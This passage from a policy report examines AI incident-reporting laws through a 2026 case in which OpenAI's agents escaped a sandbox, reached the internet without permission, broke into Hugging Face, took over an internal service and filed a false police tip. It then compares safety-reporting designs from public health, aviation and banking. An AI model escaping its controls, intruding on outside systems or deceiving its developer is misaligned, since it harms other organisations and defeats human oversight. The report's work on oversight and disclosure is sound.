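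Neither standard has any effect while the evidence is in a log that nobody has read. It is also unclear whose knowledge counts as the company's, because the incident-reporting sections do not specify whether a deadline starts when a junior engineer learns the facts or when a manager does. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, different OpenAI staff had different parts of the evidence.

Lawmakers could instead start the deadline when the incident happens. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state's House, described the bill that way, telling the radio station Cities 92.9 that developers must report incidents within 72 hours of their "occurring". Under that rule, a company that found an incident after 60 days would already be 57 days late. Companies would have a good reason to check their logs more often, but also a reason not to disclose any old incidents they found.

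The laws put some indirect pressure on large developers to look for incidents. Each developer must publish a framework that includes how it identifies critical safety incidents, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. In Illinois, auditors will check compliance starting in 2028. But each developer writes its own framework, so a developer that promises very little monitoring has little to comply with.

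### Why the Hugging Face intrusion did not count

The state of California concluded that OpenAI did not have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face under SB 53, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the intrusion did not clearly fit any of them:

| SB 53's definition | The Hugging Face intrusion |
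|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or changing or stealing them, that results in death or bodily injury | Agents copied private data and software; no reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No harm on the scale of a catastrophe, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
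| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents; no reported injuries |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents got past OpenAI's controls, but it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI or showed an increased risk of catastrophe |

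The law lists autonomous cyberattacks under catastrophic risk, so the intrusion was the right type of event, but it was far too small to qualify. Deception is the closest match because it is the only category that requires no actual harm. The exception for deliberate tests would probably not have applied, since the tests were designed to measure hacking, not deception. But breaking out of a sandbox is not necessarily deceptive, and the deception category requires both deception and a greater risk of catastrophe.

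New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have applied to the intrusion either. The EU Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the intrusion much better. It is less clear whether the Code covered models that OpenAI was testing internally, and the European Commission could not yet enforce the Code in July. If the Code applied and OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the report was due by 25 July.

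The narrow definition also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. Suppose a model takes over a hospital's computers without deceiving its developer and puts patients in imminent danger. Until someone is hurt, the event meets none of the definitions, so the 24-hour deadline does not start.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were broader. Amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, those amendments added the condition of death or bodily injury.

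### Proposals to widen the law

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California made a mistake in settling for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 because he thought it could hold back innovation. That bill would have required outside safety audits, a way to shut models down, and clearer legal liability for harm, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026).

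SB 1047 also had a 72-hour deadline based on reasonable belief. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm, even when nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed that the intrusion increased the risk, but Wiener has a fair point that his earlier bill came closer to covering it.

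OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

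The new definition would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. It would probably not have covered the agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI service, which staff discovered on 5 July, because no other organisation was involved. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would not have counted either, because the model only filled in a public form. The proposed duty to monitor may matter more than the definition, because it would apply before any deadline starts.

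On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November, including how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting proposals on 18 November. They call for broader incident reporting and would also let the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, order an emergency shutdown, and limit the use of AI to build more powerful versions of itself. These are recommendations, so SB 53's definition still applies.

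A broader definition would speed up reports only if it covered the early warning signs. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion the day after recognising it, so a duty to report the intrusion would have made little difference. If the law had also covered the internal takeover found on 5 July, California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, while New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the attack began. Officials would still have had to read the report and intervene within those three days to prevent the attack.

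### Duties to report capabilities and risks

Besides reporting incidents, companies must report what their models might do, on a different timetable. Under all three state laws, a large developer must describe in its framework the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. It must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.

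A large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can set that other schedule by specifying it in writing, while in New York and Illinois the regulator must agree to it.

None of the state laws gives a company a set number of days to report that a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra and announced this one day later. SB 53 would have allowed it to wait for the next quarterly summary, or for the model's release 28 days after the conclusion. A company that made the same finding just after sending a summary, and used the model only internally, could wait almost three months to tell the state. The best models' cyber abilities would grow by more than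 half in that time at the rate the UK AI Security Institute estimates.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The prohibition restricts what a company can say about a dangerous model but does not require it to disclose the danger sooner.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. A developer can easily measure this total and forecast it from its training plans, so it should rarely have trouble telling when a model crosses the threshold. But the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to whether a model is dangerous.

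### What whistleblower protections cover

An employee can take evidence to a regulator before the company decides that it has an incident. SB 53 gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Kodama and Chen explain that these employees may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The employees need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

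Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* adds that whistleblowers can sue if the company retaliates.

These special protections leave out much of the workforce. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who maintains servers, for example, might be the first to notice agents reaching the internet but be excluded because they aren't responsible for safety risks. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. It may not help the engineer if the event is alarming but legal.

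New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois protects the same kinds of employee as California. Large developers there must also give officers and directors quarterly summaries of employee disclosures, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar retaliation for good-faith reports of violations (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). In the EU, signatories of the Code promise not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. Since August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have also had enforceable protection.

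All three states must also provide a way for members of the public to report a critical safety incident, so a company like Hugging Face could use it. The agencies must review developers' reports but don't have to review those from the public.

### The case for narrow definitions and longer deadlines

SB 53 excludes so many incidents that its first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027, need not mention the best-documented AI break-ins of 2026. Excluding trivial events makes sense, because if every attempt to escape a sandbox were reportable, a small state office could receive far more reports than it could investigate, and a serious case could go unread. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, lists how to prioritise incident information among the main choices California faces in carrying out SB 53. A state could require a brief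 notice for a loss of control and a full report only when someone is harmed, much as the EU sets different deadlines for different harms.

Companies also worry about confidentiality, because a report may reveal trade secrets or describe a security flaw that attackers could use. The state laws address much of this concern by exempting incident reports from public-records requests. The annual summaries will be anonymous and combine information from different companies. As a result, a company can meet its deadline without the public ever learning which model was involved. The states' incident-reporting sections also don't require companies to notify an organisation harmed by their model, although other laws might.

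The length of the deadline was one of the most contentious points in New York's negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Three days is too short to finish a serious investigation, and a company that reports too soon may name the wrong cause. OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face intrusion was still unfinished when the company published its technical report, 37 days after recognising what had happened.

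The first report does not have to name a cause, however. New York requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. The company can amend the report later. The EU Code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report covering the root cause within 60 days after that. The state laws have no equivalent, and LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that they do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the company must keep. If the company can delete the logs after filing, a quick first report is less useful.

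A broader objection is that AI may soon make detailed rules obsolete. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandated transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The Carnegie report says that acting too early may lock in ineffective policies, while acting too late may leave people exposed to serious risks. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later decisions.

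Both arguments support reporting over detailed safety rules, but neither justifies defining narrowly what companies must report. A law meant to produce evidence will produce little if companies only have to report incidents that cause deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

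New York's law may be easier to adjust than California's because regulators can make rules under it, as Gluck explains in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, criticises California's law as hard to update. SB 53 does require the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year to the definitions that determine which models and developers fall under the law, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

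## Which institutional designs shorten the lag

The AI reporting laws mostly apply after a company has noticed an incident. Other fields have designs that work earlier, or that make it harder to withhold evidence or delay acting on it. Researchers have rarely compared similar institutions with and without such a design, so most of the evidence on whether these designs work comes from the performance of single systems.

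### Outside detection

People outside the responsible institution sometimes record a danger before officials do, or pass on the evidence faster. ProMED, an email service started in 1994, gathers outbreak news from local media and volunteers. Its moderators check the news and send it to subscribers. HealthMap, a newer service, searches online sources automatically every hour. These services mainly shorten reporting lag, because news of an outbreak can reach WHO without passing through a district office and a ministry. They also shorten detection lag if no official has noticed the outbreak.

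ProMED's best-known alert gave WHO only a small lead. *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), its first post about Wuhan, is timestamped 11:59 p.m. on 30 December 2019. The post was a request for information, based on a machine translation of a Chinese news report about a leaked official notice. According to an AFP report in Dawn, WHO's office in China found the Wuhan officials' statement the next day, so WHO would have learned of the outbreak then even without ProMED.

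Larger studies have found average leads of between one and 20 days. *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity* (Bahk, Scales and colleagues, 2015) matched official and unofficial reports of 111 outbreaks in 2012. The unofficial report came first in 70% of cases, and the median lead was 1.26 days. Bahk and colleagues see a steady decline from earlier leads of 16 days (Emily Chan and colleagues), ten days (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012, *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*) and four days (Tsai, Tseng and colleagues, 2013, *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*). But *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later found a lead of 20 days.

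| Study | Outbreaks from | Unofficial reports compared with | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1996 onwards | WHO's outbreak notices | 16 days |
| Mondor and colleagues | 1996–2009 | Other outbreaks, which governments reported first | 10 days (median), not statistically significant |
| Tsai and colleagues | 2003–2009 | WHO's reports on avian and swine flu | 4 days (average) |
| Bahk and colleagues | June–December 2012 | Any official source online, including ministries' social media | 1.26 days (median) |
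| Kim and colleagues | June–October 2023 | WHO's notices | 20 days (average of eight events) |

The decline is partly due to Bahk and colleagues counting a ministry's post on Twitter as an official report, since ministries post sooner than WHO publishes. Measured against WHO's notices alone, the lead was about as long in 2023 as in Chan's study. The Korean figure overstates the lead because it leaves out seven events that Korean officials first learned of from WHO. Counting those as a lead of zero lowers the average to about 11 days.

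The ten-day figure is the least reliable. Mondor and colleagues compared 103 outbreaks that unofficial sources reported first with 163 others that governments reported first, rather than comparing both kinds of report on the same outbreak. After they adjusted for region and period, the difference shrank to about 5% and was not statistically significant. They attribute this to the small sample, but the adjusted result suggests that the gap itself may be small.

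Shen, AbdelMalik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance System* that a long lead can also be spurious, because a very early alert may be about something else. They also cite studies in which unofficial alerts came between 19 days and three months after the first known case, so these services can alert before officials do and still be slow. There is room to improve, since in 117 countries the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus had been present for a median of 28 days before routine case counts showed a rise.

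The main drawback of monitoring unofficial sources is having to sort through irrelevant reports. At Korea's disease control agency, eight trained staff narrowed 99,945 items in five months to 425 events worth attention. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a longer source list for Germany's public health institute. Over two weeks, the longer list produced 35,546 articles instead of 1,138 and improved detection only slightly. Unofficial feeds also missed about a third of the official outbreak reports that Bahk and colleagues collected.

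Outside services may also lack stable funding. University of Nebraska Medical Center (2023) reported that 21 of ProMED's 38 paid editors and moderators went on strike in August 2023, during a financial crisis, after ProMED's parent organisation proposed charging subscribers. WHO's own open-source monitoring system is now more widely established, with users in over 110 member states, according to *Public health round-up*.

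An early alert may not contain the facts officials need to decide. *Beyond early warning* (McKnight, Aboushady and Lane, 2024) examined seven international outbreaks and found that important facts, such as a new way the disease spread, became official between nine days and more than four years after the first detection. Outside detection therefore does little to shorten decision lag when officials are waiting for facts that nobody has yet.

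In AI, Hugging Face acted as an outside detector in July 2026, when it disclosed an attack by AI agents before OpenAI knew that the agents were its own. An AI version of ProMED would let victims, cloud providers and security firms post unexplained intrusions before anyone knew which model was responsible. The AI Incident Database, which Convergence Analysis described in a 2024 review of AI regulation, collects incidents from news articles and other public sources, so it usually records them too late for this purpose. Outsiders also miss intrusions. At least two organisations did not notice that Claude had entered their systems, and they could not have seen anything a model did inside Anthropic's own network.

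### Protected reporting

Employees often see a danger before their organisation acknowledges it. Protected reporting lets them pass on the evidence safely, which shortens reporting lag. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has taken reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew since 1976.

It grew out of an unheeded warning. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew had discussed how low their clearance allowed them to fly. *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, recounts that United Airlines had a similar incident that October. United said it had told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that such clearances confused its crews. The FAA did not know what to do with the information.

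The FAA set up its own reporting programme in 1975 and, by AOPA's account, received no reports in six months. The pilots' union argued that people would not confess to the body that could punish them. NASA took over the job because it already studied human error in aviation and had no power over pilots' licences.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the system protects people's identities. Each report has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Unless the report describes an accident or a crime, NASA stamps the strip, sends it back as proof of filing and keeps no copy, so it no longer has the reporter's name. NASA also deletes details that would identify anyone else. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports.

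Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all these conditions hold:

- the violation was not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the person reported the event to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

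The FAA can still take action over the same event if it finds out another way. The ten-day limit gives people a reason to report quickly, and the "should have known" condition makes it harder to delay the deadline by not looking for events. AI reporting laws that depend on discovery lack this condition.

NASA (2017) counted more than 1,485,000 reports to the system and over 6,350 alert messages since it began, or about one alert for every 230 reports. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports describe no violation, so many people report without needing immunity. In one case, pilots complained about blinding glare from a solar power plant in the California desert. The system sent an alert, and the plant's operators eventually repositioned the mirrors.

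It is much less clear how many days the system saves. Reports rose from none to tens of thousands a year, but the FAA strengthened the immunity at about the same time as it brought in NASA, so nobody can tell which change mattered more. Convergence Analysis writes that the system drastically reduced the aviation death rate, but it gives no evidence, and aircraft, training and air traffic control were improving too. Voluntary reports also cannot show how common a problem is, because their number depends on who chooses to report.

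Someone still has to act on a report. The system can alert other bodies but does not make formal safety recommendations. United's warning in 1974 had reached the regulator before the crash, so a better reporting channel would not have been enough. Analysts also have to sort through many reports. NASA (2021) reported that the system issues 120 to 160 alerts and notices a year. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* gives a figure of 100,000 reports a year, so analysts would have to pick out one in every 600 to 800.

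An AI version of the aviation system would need different protections, because engineers at AI companies mainly fear their employer, while pilots mainly fear the regulator. Immunity from fines would not help an engineer who could be dismissed or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and the special protections in state AI laws cover only some staff. It would also be harder to keep reports anonymous. The aviation system replaces airport names with "Airport ZZZ", which works because thousands of airports have similar problems. But only a few companies train frontier models, so a useful description of an incident might identify the company and even the team.

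Confidential reporting channels could shorten the lag considerably. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission, about six weeks before other agents broke into Hugging Face. A confidential channel might have brought this to someone outside the team, but the recipient would have needed the expertise to see why it mattered and the authority to demand an answer.

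### Trigger rules

A trigger rule shortens decision lag by setting in advance how much evidence is enough to act. It works well for tsunami centres because an earthquake's magnitude is available within minutes. Such a rule is harder to apply well in US banking law because the trigger depends on figures that a troubled bank reports about itself.

In the 1980s regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, which raised the eventual cost to taxpayers. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a rule that requires regulators to act as a bank's capital falls through set levels. Several of these levels are percentages of total assets. A bank with capital of 5% or more can count as well capitalised. A bank below 4% must limit its growth and submit a plan to raise capital, and below 3% the restrictions tighten. At 2% or less, on a slightly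 different measure of capital, regulators must normally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days.

A bank's capital falls only when it records its losses. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of assets and $600 million of capital, and borrowers will never repay $500 million of its loans. If the bank writes off only $50 million, its capital ratio is 550/9,950, or 5.5%, and the rule requires nothing. If it writes off all $500 million, the ratio is 100/9,500, or 1.1%, and regulators have 90 days to close it.

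In 2011, following the 2008 financial crisis, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined banks that had entered regulators' corrective process because of falling capital and then failed. Every one caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund, and the losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as those from failed banks that had never entered the process. The GAO concluded that capital is a late signal, because trouble with a bank's loans, earnings or management usually shows first. A joint review by the inspectors general of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer also found that capital could lag behind other signs of trouble.

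These audits may understate the rule's benefits because they compared only failed banks, which leaves out any bank that raised new capital because of the rule and survived. Regulators told the GAO that the rule encouraged banks to raise capital and helped regulators close failing banks in an orderly way. But the rule could shorten only the delay after its trigger was reached, and by then many banks were beyond saving.

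### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023 shows what can happen when the trigger is not met and supervisors have to rely on judgement. At the end of 2022 the bank's capital ratios were well above the required levels. It had about $16 billion of equity, but accounting rules allowed it to leave out of that figure about $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity.

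Supervisors at the Federal Reserve knew about many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed. In November 2021 they issued six formal findings about how it managed its access to cash. In August 2022 they lowered their rating of its governance and began preparing an enforcement agreement. In November 2022 they issued a finding about its exposure to interest rates. The agreement was still unfinished when the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on 8 March 2023. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and regulators closed it the following morning.

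The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. It said supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems and too concerned with gathering more evidence and reaching consensus. Some staff described pressure to meet a higher burden of proof before reaching a conclusion. The GAO's review also found that supervisors had not escalated their concerns in time.

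This was mostly decision lag, and it lasted about 16 months if counted from the findings on cash. That start date is debatable, because the early findings concerned poor risk management and did not show that the bank was about to fail. The speed of the run also surprised almost everyone. Even so, supervisors could have insisted that the bank fix its risk management without predicting a run.

In 2011, the GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on signs other than capital, but they had not adopted any by 2023. Regulators could escalate any serious finding that a bank leaves open for six months. At Silicon Valley Bank, this rule would have escalated any of the November 2021 findings that were still open in May 2022, ten months before the bank failed. It would also have escalated findings at banks that never failed, and some supervisors might have avoided recording a finding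 so that the six-month count would not start.

An AI trigger therefore needs an indicator that moves early. Harm to another organisation, like a fall in capital, can be measured only after the damage has happened. An agent reaching the internet from a sealed test is an earlier sign and easy to define. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts and Anthropic's automatic block both respond to early signs like this, but each company can change its own rule. Capabilities are harder to define a trigger for, because the computing power used in training is only a rough guide to danger and test scores can mislead.

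### Published timeliness targets

The 7-1-7 target gives countries seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete an early response. Only the first two parts concern recognition lag. Supporters hope that a simple public target will make delays visible and push governments to fix the causes.

Bochner and colleagues tried it on 41 events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials chose events that had usable records and represented the risks their country faced. They worked out the dates from existing reports, listed what had slowed or helped each stage, and checked the results at a one-day workshop.

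| Target | Events that met it |
|---|---|
| Detect within 7 days | 22 of 41 (54%) |
| Notify within 1 day | 29 of 41 (71%) |
| Complete early response within 7 days | 20 of 41 (49%) |
| All three | 11 of 41 (27%) |

Six of the 11 outbreaks of haemorrhagic fevers such as Lassa met all three targets, but none of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles did. Health workers may be more alert to a frightening disease than to a familiar one. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect or recognise the disease. For notification, it was that whoever found the event did not tell the right authority.

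These results are useful for deciding what to fix, but they do not show that the target made anyone faster. Bochner and colleagues looked back at events that had mostly happened before these countries adopted the target, and had no comparison group. They also acknowledge that the results could have looked better because the officials who chose and dated the events were assessing their own work.

A larger sample comes from Thailand, which piloted the target in 2024 and extended it nationwide in 2025. Watakulsin and colleagues found that 50% of 1,435 events met all three parts. This is nearly twice the share in the five-country study, but Thailand counted every event that met its national criteria, while the other countries picked a few serious ones. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the target's effect.

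None of the Thai events in hotels met the full target. Owners' fear of losing business might explain this, but guests also leave before doctors can connect their illnesses. Without separate figures for hotels, the overall figure of 50% would have hidden the problem.

There is better evidence that officials act faster when they have the resources to do so. Bochner and colleagues cite a Nigerian study in which the median time to respond to an outbreak fell from six days to two after the country set up a flexible fund for investigations. The time saved came after notification, so the fund did not shorten recognition lag, but the result suggests that a target needs funding.

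An AI company could publish the same kind of dates for every incident, because its logs are more precise than most clinic records. It would need a firm rule for choosing the start date. If OpenAI's 2026 incident is counted from the break-in at Hugging Face, the company could have met the first two parts of a 7-1-7 target. If it is counted from when agents first reached the internet without permission, OpenAI missed the one-day notification target by at least a month.

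### Authority to speak without consent

An institution may know about a danger but need the affected party's permission to announce it. A body that can announce it without permission should have a shorter decision or disclosure lag, at least when the affected party has something to lose from the announcement.

| Body | Does it need the affected party's consent to speak? | What it still depends on |
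|---|---|---|
| Pacific Tsunami Warning Center | No | A shared network of seismometers |
| ProMED | No | Volunteers, local media and funding |
| WHO, when it publishes a verified outbreak notice | Generally yes | Laboratory results and national officials |
| WHO's Director-General, when declaring a PHEIC | No, but must consult the country | Information that mostly comes from governments |
| UK AI Security Institute, when it tests a new model | No general duty to obtain consent to its conclusions | Developers' willingness to provide the model |

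Kluberg and colleagues come closest to a measurement. In their sample of outbreaks, the median time from the start of an outbreak was 36 days to laboratory confirmation and 49 days to WHO verification. They note that verification generally needs both a laboratory result and the consent of national authorities. The 13-day difference gives a rough idea of how much time consent and paperwork might take together, but it is not the delay in any particular outbreak. Bodies that do not need consent also often do not wait for a laboratory result.

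WHO has used its independence to speak against a member's wishes. During the SARS epidemic in April 2003, it advised travellers to avoid Toronto over the objections of Canadian officials, who thought the advice unjustified and damaging. WHO withdrew the advice within a week, and the experience might make it hesitate to oppose a member again.

An institution with the authority to act can still be slow, as WHO was when it took four months to convene a committee on Ebola in 2014. Independence removes one reason for delay, but an independent institution can still delay for other reasons, such as fear of a false alarm and the need to keep governments cooperating.

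For AI, the power to obtain evidence may matter more than the power to publish it. The UK AI Security Institute was able to report in December 2026 that OpenAI's newest models had beaten its hardest network test only because OpenAI had given it the models. An institute that depends on voluntary access has a reason to avoid offending the companies, as WHO did with China in January 2020. A stronger institute would have a legal right to inspect incident logs and test models that companies use only internally, and could publish its findings after removing details that would help attackers.

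### Provisional and graded alarms

Provisional warnings and graded scales shorten decision lag by letting an institution report a risk before it is certain. Tsunami centres provide the best evidence for provisional warnings, while the case for graded scales is still mostly theoretical. Both suit AI capabilities well, as OpenAI's two-step declaration on GPT-6 Astra showed. The first step has to be easy to reverse, or a company will be as reluctant to take it as to make the final declaration.

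### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Tsunami centres in several countries can read the same seismometers, but AI has no equivalent shared sensors. Until a model affects someone outside the company, its developer usually holds all the evidence, including the records that would show whether the developer was slow to acknowledge a crossing. Without access to those records, a regulator cannot confirm that no threshold was crossed during a period without reports, or challenge a developer that dates a crossing too late.

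Thresholds are also more contested. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that they stay within it. US nuclear operators must show that the chance of reactor core damage is below one in 10,000 per reactor each year. At the time, before California's law, AI companies mostly set their own loosely defined limits and decided what to do if a model passed them. State laws now require large developers to publish their thresholds, but the developers still choose them.

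Nuclear power differs less from AI than it seems to. Nobody can observe a yearly risk of one in 10,000 directly, so operators calculate it from models of how equipment fails. Britain relies less on fixed numbers and asks operators to show that they have reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which leaves room for judgement. Besides lacking fixed numbers, AI developers lack the decades of operating experience that nuclear engineers use to estimate how often things go wrong.

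Recognition is easier in AI than in public health in some respects. WHO depends on 196 states, many of which cannot afford good laboratories, whereas only a few wealthy companies train frontier models, and an inspector could realistically visit them all. A health ministry also cannot go back and test every patient who had a fever months ago, but if AI companies keep complete logs of what their agents do, investigators can search them again when they learn what to look for. Anthropic searched records of 141,006 test runs in about a day.

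### How the designs compare

When a design can start to help matters as much as which stage it shortens. In OpenAI's case, protected reporting could have helped from late May and a trigger rule from 27 June, both before the break-in at Hugging Face. Outside detection could have helped only after the attack had begun. The ratings in the table are for evidence on whether each design sped up recognition, which is a stricter test than whether people used or liked it.

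| Design | Stage it shortens | Strength of evidence | Fit to AI incidents | Fit to AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside detection | Reporting, sometimes detection | Moderate: several studies of outbreaks, with average leads of about 1 to 20 days | Good once a model affects outsiders, poor before | Poor unless outside testers get early access |
| Protected reporting | Reporting | Weak on speed, though people clearly use it | Good if it protects staff from their employer | Good, since staff see test results first |
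| Trigger rules | Decision | Moderate for tsunamis, mixed for banks | Good for clear events, such as an escape from a sealed test | Fair, because test scores can mislead |
| Published timeliness targets | Detection and reporting | Weak: studies measured performance, not the target's effect | Good with a fixed start date and complete logs | Poor, because the crossing date is usually unknown |
| Authority to speak without consent | Decision and disclosure | Weak: a few cases and indirect comparisons | Good if the body can inspect logs | Good if the body can test unreleased models |
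| Provisional and graded alarms | Decision | Moderate for provisional warnings, weak for graded scales | Good, if first reports can be incomplete | Good, if early measures are easy to reverse |
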